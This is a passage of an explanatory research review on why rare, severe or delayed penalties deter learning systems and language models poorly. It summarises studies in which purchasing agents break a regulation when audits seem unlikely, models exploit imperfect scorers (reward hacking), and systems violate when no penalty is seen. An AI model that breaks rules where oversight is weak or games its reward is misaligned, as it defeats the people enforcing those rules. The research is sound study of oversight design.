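With a rare, severe penalty, most learners make the opposite mistake and overvalue violating. Suppose learners follow the same rule under the second schedule (p = 0.01, f = 12,000), where the true average is −20. In their twelve attempts, 89 per cent of them are never fined, so they put the value of violating at +100. The average estimate across all learners is still too pessimistic, at about −79, because the few who are fined hold very low estimates.

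In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell proved that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average and a symmetric spread of outcomes, even if the learner follows the best possible learning policy. But if the gamble is negatively skewed, risk-seeking behaviour can emerge. A violation with a small chance of a huge fine is negatively skewed, since it offers many small gains and a rare large loss.

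### Risk aversion without a curved utility function

Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) showed in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* that learning from rewards can produce risk aversion without a concave utility function. They simulated bees that foraged on blue and yellow flowers and learned from the nectar they found. Over 500 generations, a program recombined the learning rules of the bees that gathered the most nectar.

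Niv and colleagues then gave the evolved bees a choice between two colours of flower with the same average amount of nectar. One colour always held 0.5 microlitres, while the other held 1 microlitre in half its flowers and nothing in the rest. The bees clearly preferred the constant flowers. Bees that had evolved in a world without variable flowers did too, so the preference had not simply evolved in response to variable flowers.

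The bees had a high learning rate, about 0.8, so after one empty flower a bee's estimate for that colour fell almost to zero. The bee then switched to the constant colour, and while it stayed there, it learned nothing new about the first colour. Niv and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions about how the bees choose, that any learning rate above zero produces some risk aversion and that higher rates produce more.

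The reason is easiest to see for a common way of choosing, in which a learner violates with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−cV)).

The learner violates with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−cV)), where V is its running value for violating, complying is worth 0, and c is its sensitivity to differences in value. V changes only when the learner violates, so each V lasts for an average of 1/q, or 1 + e^(−cV), decisions. Low values therefore last much longer than high ones. If c is 2 and half of violations leave V at +1 and the other half leave it at −1, the high value lasts about 1.1 decisions on average and the low value about 8.4. The learner then violates on only 21 per cent of occasions, although violating and complying are equally good on average.

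The same argument works for any spread of outcomes with an average of zero. Because e^(−cV) curves upwards, its average exceeds 1 whenever V varies, and the share of violations falls below a half. The curve that makes the learner look risk averse comes from how long it waits before trying again, even if its rewards are linear. But the argument applies only in the long run. At p = 0.0001, the learner needs tens of thousands of violations to incur more than a few penalties, and until then it may look risk seeking.

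*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves a related result for the epsilon-greedy method, which picks the option that looks best except for occasional random choices. When one option always gives the same reward and the others give rewards spread symmetrically around that amount, the method eventually picks the fixed reward almost every time. In simulations with asymmetric rewards, this risk aversion was weaker but still present. The proof also assumes certain conditions on how the learning rate changes over time.

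### What weakens the effect

The hot stove effect depends on the learner seeing only the results of its own choices. If a learner that complies also sees what violating would have brought, it corrects its low estimate of the value of violating. Denrell's 2007 paper predicts that people take more risks when they see the outcomes of options they didn't choose. A developer could provide this information by training a system on recorded violations and their scores. But at p = 0.01, about 99 in 100 recordings would show a gain of 100, so training on a modest sample would often weaken deterrence.

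Denrell and March found that learners take on more risky and unfamiliar options if they adapt slowly, choose imprecisely or remember less reliably. But such learners also persist longer with options that really are bad.

How slow learning must be to avoid this bias depends on the task. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* uses a task in which a risky option pays more on average than a safe one. A learner with a running value and the choice rule above comes to prefer the safe option when its learning rate × (1 + c) exceeds 2. If c is 4, that means a learning rate above 0.4. The threshold would change with different payoffs. In the paper's simulations, a modest tendency to copy other learners also reduced the bias, because it led learners to sample the risky option again.

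The hot stove effect mostly helps an enforcer, because a system that has received one severe penalty may comply for a long time without further checks. But this helps only with systems that have been penalized, and rarer checks penalize fewer systems.

### Why identical systems can end up far apart

Suppose 100 copies of a system train separately under the third schedule (p = 0.0001, f = 1,200,000). Suppose also, for simplicity, that each copy violates at every opportunity until its first penalty and never again. About 90 copies are still violating after 1,000 opportunities, about 37 after 10,000, and about five after 30,000.

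No copy has any attitude to risk. All of them follow the same rule, and they differ only in whether they have been penalised yet. But the average violation rate falls from 90 per cent early in training to 5 per cent late in training, while violating loses 20 on average throughout. A researcher who looked only at the average rate might therefore think the systems were risk seeking at first and properly cautious later.

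It is unsafe to infer a risk attitude from a single trained system, because its behavior may depend on whether it happened to be penalized during training. Repeating the training from the same starting point with different random draws would help reveal this. If the penalized runs comply and the others don't, chance explains the difference. If the designers had built risk aversion into the training objective, and each run had seen enough penalties, the runs would behave similarly.

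The split is worse if developers train several copies and keep the one with the highest reward. Under the third schedule, the copies with the highest reward after 1,000 opportunities are those that violated every time and were never checked, so developers would discard the copies that had learned to comply.

Technical settings can also lead some agents in a population to take more risk than others. In *A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds* (2021), simulated agents learned to reach a goal either by a predictable route or through a region where random noise disturbed their movements. They used Q-learning, which keeps a running value for each action in each situation. An agent's route depended on its learning rate, and agents with higher rates moved to the predictable route sooner. If the learning rate fell during training, as engineers often arrange,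 the population stayed in the noisy region. Someone trying only to make training more stable could therefore change a system's apparent taste for risk.

### How avoidance fades when the penalties stop

The simple learner in the first example keeps its value for violating at −700 until it violates again, whatever else it learns. A neural network, however, stores what it has learned in shared numerical weights, so training on other things can alter its estimate of an act it no longer tries. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

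In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) studied the problem in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. These systems train repeatedly on a store of recent experience. Once a system has learned to avoid a disaster, its new experience contains no disasters, and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. The system can then drift back to the actions that led to disaster. According to Lipton and colleagues, a larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it drops out of the store along with the disaster it was attached to.

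They demonstrated this with a toy game in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The best policy is to climb to a certain point and then turn back. The network first learned to avoid falling. As training continued, it began to move uphill everywhere, because higher positions had always earned more in its recent experience, and it fell again.

The proposed remedy was a second network that predicted whether a disaster was near. It kept its own permanent store of dangerous situations, and training subtracted its prediction from the value of approaching them. In the hill game, systems with this addition took at most 14 attempts to stop falling. Showing the original network its past disasters more often did not help. Results in Atari games were more mixed. In Seaquest, the addition raised the score but left the rate of disasters about the same.

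Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found a similar pattern with a policy-gradient method. In the game Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the system's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. In one version, the penalty for a catastrophe was larger than anything the system could earn in a game. That system soon learned to avoid the area most of the time, but its catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero.

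To find out why, Saunders and colleagues used another version in which a program blocked the forbidden moves and counted how often the system tried them. They varied whether the system kept learning and whether it chose its moves with some randomness.

| How the system chose its moves | Still learning | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the likeliest move | Yes | 0.079 |
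| With some randomness | No | 0.003 |
| Always the likeliest move | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't reduce attempts at forbidden moves while the system was still learning, so random slips can't be the main cause. Stopping the learning reduced the attempts in both cases. Even after the system had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move swung between one in a billion and 30 per cent.

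In these experiments, every catastrophe had immediate consequences, equivalent to a detection probability (p) of 1. Rare checks would make forgetting more harmful. If each relapse lasts until the next penalty, it involves one violation when the enforcer checks everything, an average of 100 at p = 0.01 and an average of 10,000 at p = 0.0001. Each unchecked violation earns its gain of 100 and strengthens the habit.

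Both experiments are old for the field and used small networks that learned simple games from scratch. They show how forgetting can happen, but their rates are weak evidence about a large language model. Such a model starts from extensive earlier training, and developers often keep it close to its original version, which should slow the drift. But the underlying problem remains, which is why the method of Zhao and colleagues deliberately produces bad outputs during training. Ending training before release also stops this kind of drift, as it did in Pong, but any later training can start it again.

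### Risk aversion that designers install

Designers can also make a system risk averse on purpose by changing what the training maximises. A popular choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023), for instance, builds a 5 per cent CVaR into deep Q-learning. The next table applies this measure to the three schedules, with complying still scored at 0.

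| Detection probability | Severity | Average result of violating | Average of the worst 5% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | −20 | −140 |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | −20 | −2,300 |
| 0.0001 | 1,200,000 | −20 | −2,300 |

The last two rows are the same because, when the detection probability is below 5 per cent, the worst twentieth of results contains every penalty. The average of that twentieth is 100 − (p × f)/0.05, so it depends only on the expected penalty, which counts 20 times as much. The enforcer can therefore still make up for less detection with a proportionally larger fine, but the fines needed are much smaller than for a risk-neutral system. At p = 0.01, a fine just above 500 deters this system, compared with 10,000 for a risk-neutral one. At p = 0.0001, the fines are 50,000 and 1 million respectively.

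Experiments show that such objectives can change behaviour even when average rewards are almost equal. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) used a game in which a short path to the goal runs along a cliff and a longer path is safer, adjusted so that both paths had similar average rewards. Systems trained with a standard policy-gradient method and a risk-averse one scored almost the same on average (0.484 and 0.479), but the standard one fell off the cliff more often.

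Risk aversion built into an agent doesn't always work as its designers expect. In *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents designed to avoid variable rewards to different degrees crossed a grid with dangerous squares. At intermediate levels of aversion, the agents still went through a risky narrow corridor, but they waited a couple of moves before reaching the goal because this made the timing of the reward more predictable.

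A more basic limit is that a risk-averse objective gives more weight to bad outcomes in the data but can't supply missing ones. If a run of 1,000 violations contains no penalty, which happens nine times in ten under the third schedule, its worst 5 per cent of results are all gains of 100. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of existing methods, which tend to overlook risks when data are scarce. Many of these methods estimate quantiles, such as the result that only 1 per cent of attempts fall below, and these estimates vary greatly from one sample to the next when outcomes are sparse.

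Somavaji NS and colleagues' method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, results beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold roughly follow a known family of curves. The method fits such a curve to the bad results a system has had and uses it to estimate how likely even worse ones are. They report that it did better than other risk-averse methods on a range of benchmark tasks.

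This could work well when small accidents give some warning of large ones, as skids might for a self-driving car. A fixed fine gives no such warning, because every violation before the first penalty has the same result. In the running example that result is a gain of 100, and no curve fitted to those gains could predict a loss of 1,200,000. For a system to learn this way, an enforcer would have to vary the penalties, making small ones common and large ones rare, and so would have to check more often.

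### How training discounts a late penalty

Training methods for tasks with many steps usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …,

which stops when the episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task, ends. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designers choose. It has the same form as the steady discounting of the human model, but it applies to each step and not to each year. Saunders and colleagues used 0.99.

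With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 30 steps away keeps 74 per cent of its weight, the same share that a penalty a year away kept for the released Italian prisoners. Whether the system is more or less patient than they were depends on how long a step lasts. Thirty steps take about a second if each is one frame of a video game, but six weeks if each is a working day.

Designers choose γ for technical reasons, not to express a view about the future. A lower value makes learning easier, and Lipton and colleagues cite work showing that it can keep a system from relying too heavily on an inaccurate model of its surroundings. The system may therefore neglect late penalties because of a choice made for unrelated reasons.

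A larger penalty can make up for discounting. At a γ of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away keeps only 0.7 per cent of its weight, so an expected penalty of 120 counts as about 0.8. To deter a gain of 100, the expected penalty must exceed about 15,200. At p = 0.01, this requires a fine of about 1.52 million, compared with 10,000 without discounting. As with people, the delay multiplies the necessary fine by the same factor at every detection probability, here about 152. But the system would still have to receive the fine during training, and the training would have to link that fine to an action 500 steps earlier.

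A penalty that arrives after the episode has ended has no effect, however severe it is. The sum of rewards doesn't include it, even when γ is 1 and nothing is discounted. If penalties take 100 steps to arrive and an episode lasts 500, every violation in the last 100 steps goes unpunished, and a system that can tell how far along the episode is may learn to violate late. People have no exact equivalent of this cut-off, except perhaps a penalty that would fall due after their death.

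The developer can correct this by waiting for the audit result before recording the score, then subtracting any penalty from the reward of the attempt that caused it. The penalty then counts in full, however long the audit takes. This is easier with software than with people, who have usually spent the proceeds by the time they are fined. But waiting slows training, and it doesn't address violations that nobody audits.

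Neither a low γ nor a short episode produces present bias, because neither makes a system reverse its ranking of the same two outcomes as they get closer. For example, a violation might bring an immediate gain of 100 and an expected penalty of 120 that arrives 50 steps later. At a γ of 0.99, the penalty is discounted to 73 when the opportunity arises, so violating ranks higher. The ranking is the same however far in advance the choice is evaluated, as it is for people who discount at a constant rate.

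Hyperbolic discounting would make the system's preference reverse as the opportunity approaches. Suppose an outcome t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01t). When the opportunity arises, the penalty counts as 80, less than the gain, so violating looks better. From 500 steps away, the gain counts as 16.7 and the penalty as 18.5, so complying looks better. At that distance, the system would give up a little reward to remove the opportunity, whereas the system with steady discounting would not.

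A designer could build such a system from steady discounts. The weight 1/(1 + kt) equals the average of g^(kt) over all values of g between 0 and 1, and each g^(kt) is a steady discount with its own factor. A system could therefore learn a separate value for each of many discount factors and act on the average of those values. Present bias of this kind would be designed in deliberately, like CVaR, whereas the hot stove effect needs only a learner that tries an option less after a bad result.

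## How do language models respond to a stated or experienced risk of penalty?

A language model can encounter a penalty in training or in a conversation. In training, a penalty changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. In a conversation, the weights stay fixed, and the penalty appears in the text given to the model, either as a stated probability and fine or as a record of earlier outcomes. That record stops affecting the model when the conversation ends, unless someone copies it into the next one.

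A developer can avoid the sampling problem that makes rare penalties weak in training by stating the odds in the model's instructions. Whether a stated penalty deters the model then depends on how the model uses the probability and the fine. In most experiments, the fine falls on an imaginary player or on the company the model works for, so the model itself loses nothing.

### Choices with stated odds

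Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between pairs of gambles. In some versions they stated the probabilities, and in others they showed a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. They also varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Each model answered every version ten times. The benchmark was a chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value, like the risk-neutral violator in Becker's argument.

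The models fell into two groups, neither of which chose much like people. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering, were close to the benchmark. Across all versions, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with it at between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. For people, it was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked problems on which people tend to depart from expected value.

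Conversational models also changed their choices when the options appeared in a different order or when gains became losses. An enforcer might therefore get a different response from such a model by describing a fine as a lost bonus, even if the amount were the same.

Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices to describe attitudes to risk. Its risk parameter is 1 for a risk-neutral chooser, lower for a risk-averse one and higher for a risk-seeking one. Its weighting parameter is below 1 for a chooser who overweights small probabilities. A third parameter, decisiveness, measures how reliably choices follow the calculated values. It could range from 0.01, which means almost random choice, to 1,000. The table gives decisiveness for losses only, since a penalty is a loss.

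| Chooser | Risk, stated odds | Weighting, stated odds | Decisiveness, stated odds | Risk, past outcomes | Weighting, past outcomes | Decisiveness, past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 802 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 711 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 857 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 244 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 23 |
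| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 149 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 42 | 1.57 | 0.82 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 39 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 7 |

With stated odds, almost every row shows mild risk aversion and mild overweighting of small probabilities. If these estimates are right, a rare, severe penalty would be somewhat more effective than a frequent, mild one with the same expected value. But the data come from only three pairs of gambles, so many combinations of the risk and weighting parameters could fit them. When Ge and colleagues fitted a more standard version of the formula to the human choices, the risk parameter fell from 0.87 to 0.04 and the weighting parameter from 0.79 to 0.13, and the fit was about as good. They advise interpreting the estimates cautiously.

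The two groups of models differ more clearly in how decisively they choose. GPT-4.1's choices between losses with stated odds were close to random, so raising the fine or the chance of detection would not reliably change them. Becker's trade of severe penalties for rare checks would work on a reasoning model that consistently followed expected value.

Training seems to account for much of the difference between the groups. When Ge and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of the same open-weight models, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning usually made choices closer to expected value. Asking a conversational model for a one-sentence explanation also tended to move its choices closer, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less.

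### Choices from past outcomes

All the models moved away from expected value when they were given past outcomes instead of probabilities, while people moved towards it. The models' shift was fairly small for the leading reasoning models but large for conversational models and most of the open reasoning models. Many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20, which suggests that text length was not the obstacle.

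A short record, like a short training run, will usually not include a rare penalty. Even a model that calculated the average from such a record perfectly would estimate the value of violating at 100.

In another experiment, described in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had two models produce the record through their own choices. The models chose between two options 100 times without knowing the odds. The safe option always paid 0. The risky option paid 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, so it lost 0.1 on average. After each round, the models saw what both options had paid. Half the agents had this history only as earlier messages in the conversation, while the other half also received a full list of past rounds with every new question.

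| Chooser | History in earlier messages | Full list with each question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85% risky | 74% risky |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% risky | 90% risky |

The rate among people who did the same task was 71 per cent, lower than any of these. In a mirror-image task, the risky option lost 1 nine times in ten and gained 10 otherwise. It was slightly better than the safe option on average, but the models chose it only 14 to 49 per cent of the time, so a general tendency to gamble can't explain their choices. In both tasks they acted as if the rare outcome counted for too little, as people often do when they learn from experience.

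The reasons seem to differ between models and people, though. Right after a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option, but by the following round they had almost entirely returned to it. Horowitz and Plonsky compared each choice with the rule of picking whichever option paid more in the last round. In the task with the rare loss, the rule matched between 81 and 98 per cent of the models' choices and 67 per cent of people's. People were least cautious three rounds after the loss, and their caution then rose gradually to a peak about 12 to 15 rounds after it.

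The last-round rule is an extreme case of relying on a few remembered occasions, since it uses only the latest one. Someone who followed it exactly, and always saw what violating would have brought, would violate with probability 1 − p, however far the fine exceeded the gain. They would violate 50 per cent of the time under the first schedule, 99 per cent under the second and 99.99 per cent under the third. In the experiment, where the loss had a probability of 0.1, the rule predicts 90 per cent risky choices, and GPT-4o mini with the full list chose the risky option at that rate.

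A deployed agent that complied would seldom see what a violation would have brought. After one penalty, it might therefore comply for the rest of the conversation (the hot stove effect), without any change to its weights. Horowitz and Plonsky showed the results of both options, so this effect could not arise in their study.

Both models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, which left them no space to work out an average. More recent reasoning models came much closer to expected value in the study by Ge and colleagues, so the last-round rule probably describes them poorly. But those models chose only once, from a finished record, which is easier than making 100 choices in a row.

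### Purchasing agents and a small fine

Gambles with points involve penalties but leave out an important part of real enforcement, the rule about what people must do. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions asked for good value, mentioned tight budgets, and included a note from the legal department that a state regulation required purchases over $1,000 to use vendors with a particular environmental certificate. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800 but had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver.

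Ten of the twelve models chose a certified vendor every time when they were told the rule but no penalty was mentioned. They almost never did so without the rule. Okamoto and colleagues then told the models that random audits enforced the rule, that being flagged was "unlikely but possible", and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100 to 48 per cent in Gemma 4, and from 83 to 62 per cent in GLM 4.7 Flash. Five models stayed at 100 per cent. The other four fell by between 4 and 12 percentage points, but with at most 25 usable answers per condition, drops of that size could be due to chance.

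The falls in Gemini and Gemma are too large for that, and they recurred when Okamoto and colleagues replaced "requires" with "mandates" or "must use". Under the small fine, compliance was then 24 to 36 per cent for Gemini and 40 to 48 per cent for Gemma.

Breaking the rule saved $2,400, exactly the amount of the fine. Even a certain fine would only have cancelled the saving, so an agent that considered only expected cost would have bought from the cheapest vendor. A fine this small could not be expected to deter on its own, but surprisingly, these models complied more when they knew of no penalty.

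Okamoto and colleagues' explanation is that the agent treats a fine as a price for breaking the rule. But the agent also learned from the added text that audits were unlikely, whereas the bare rule didn't specify how strictly the state enforced it. Without that text, a model might have assumed frequent checks or a heavier punishment. The experiment didn't include a version that mentioned the fine but not the chance of an audit, so it can't separate these explanations.

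The effect of a fine also depended on how firmly the note stated the rule. The neutral version said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, and the permissive version added that the company could still use any vendor. The table shows compliance for three of the models.

| Model and wording | No fine | "Unlikely but possible", $2,400 | "Possible", $4,800 | "Likely", $7,200 |
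|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, firm | 100% | 34% | 86% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, neutral | 40% | 10% | 66% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, permissive | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, firm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, neutral | 60% | 8% | 83% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, permissive | 0% | 4% | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, firm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, neutral | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
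| GPT-OSS-120B, permissive | 0% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The small fine did not change Grok's behaviour when the rule was a command, but Grok almost stopped complying when the wording was neutral. Attaching a fine to an optional rule raised GPT-OSS's compliance from zero to 74 per cent, although paying the fine would still have cost no more than complying. These models were clearly responding to more than an expected cost. A penalty can weaken an obligation that a model already follows or make an optional rule look like an obligation.

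The likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine rise together across the columns, so either could explain the recovery at the higher levels. The models also never saw a numerical probability. Okamoto and colleagues read the three descriptions as 20, 50 and 80 per cent for their own analysis, which gives expected fines of $480, $2,400 and $5,760. To compare severity with detection, they would have had to keep the expected fine constant, for example by pairing those probabilities with fines of $12,000, $4,800 and $3,000.

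Another part of the experiment came closer to changing only the chance of detection. An employee told the agent that, according to a contact at another company, audits in the area basically never happened. The stated fine stayed at $2,400 and the wording stayed neutral. With this remark, compliance fell from 50 to 5 per cent in Nemotron 3 Super and from 68 to 24 per cent in Llama 4 Maverick, but hardly changed in GPT-OSS. The remark also hinted at what the employee wanted, so some of the drop may reflect a tendency to please the employee.

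Compliance rose sharply when the agent heard that another of the company's offices had just been fined for a similar purchase. Under the small fine, it rose from 8 to 92 per cent for Grok and from 12 to 80 per cent for Gemini. The message printed in the paper gives the other office's fine as $4,800, twice the amount in the legal note, so it may have made the penalty seem more severe as well as more likely. News that another office had escaped an audit lowered compliance by a smaller amount, and the change was statistically significant in only two models.

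A single vivid report of a penalty can therefore influence these models more than a statement that audits are unlikely. This could help an enforcer who checks rarely, because one penalty can be reported to any number of agents. But it also makes the models' response depend on which case someone happens to mention, whatever the true rate of checks.

### Simulated offenders and players who can punish

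A few researchers who use language models to simulate people have varied punishment in their simulations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, gave Qwen2.5-72B 10,000 invented personal profiles and asked it what each person would do when tempted by theft, assault or paid sex. They added one of six statements about punishment, ranging from no consequences to extremely severe ones. Simulated crime fell as the statements became harsher, and there was none from the fourth level ("serious consequences likely") onward.

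That wording combines the likelihood of punishment with its severity, and the lowest level describes people who "rarely get in trouble", so this study can't separate the two either. It also doesn't show that the threat deterred the model, because the model was predicting what somebody else would do. Those predictions vary between models. When given no statement about punishment, Llama 3.3 predicted an assault rate of 12 per cent in one country, while Qwen predicted 0.25 per cent, close to the official 0.26 per cent.

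*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) had groups of four Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds of a public-goods game. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could put some in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off. In one condition, players could then punish another player by paying one token to take three from them.

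In experiments with people, the option to punish other players raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among the models, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. One likely reason is that the punishments often fell on the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, so contributing did not protect them. Calling the sanction a "fee" instead of a "punishment" had no consistent effect, which does not support the idea that models treat a sanction as a price when it is named like one.

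Teo's study is a working draft that covers a single family of older models. Its software recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not parse a model's answer. The study varied whether punishment was possible, not how its probability and severity were combined.

### A test with a constant expected penalty

None of these experiments holds the expected penalty constant while varying the penalty's probability and size, and there appears to be no published test that does so for a penalty a model reads about in a conversation. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) does so in training. It studies models that earn reward from an imperfect scoring program without giving correspondingly better answers, and compares that reward to what economists call rent, a form of unearned income. Audits with fines are one of the remedies it tests.

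The experiment combined an audit probability of 0.02 with a fine of 50, 0.05 with a fine of 20, and 0.2 with a fine of 5, so the expected fine was 1 in each case, in the units of the reward. There were three training runs of 600 steps for each combination and three with no audits. The main measure was how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers.

The researchers decided in advance to conclude that certainty matters more than severity if the judge's preference rose with the audit probability and the confidence interval excluded zero. An interval entirely within 0.03 of zero would be consistent with Becker's model. The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit probability, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.065, so frequent, mild audits did better than rare, severe ones.

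The rarest audits barely improved on having none, with win rates of 0.672 and 0.666. But they did cut a second measure, the capture index, from 0.41 to 0.20. A developer who looked only at that index might have thought rare, severe audits were working well.

The direction of the result fits the square-root limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of a rare penalty. If violations are equally common, that limit is about three times higher at an audit probability of 0.2 than at 0.02. If the training algorithm rescaled or clipped large fines, that would also have weakened the rare audits, and the two causes can't be distinguished by comparing win rates alone.

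The difference between runs with the rarest and the most frequent audits is modest, about four percentage points, and is based on nine audited runs. Even the rarest audits in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* were twice as frequent as the checks in the second schedule and 200 times as frequent as those in the third.
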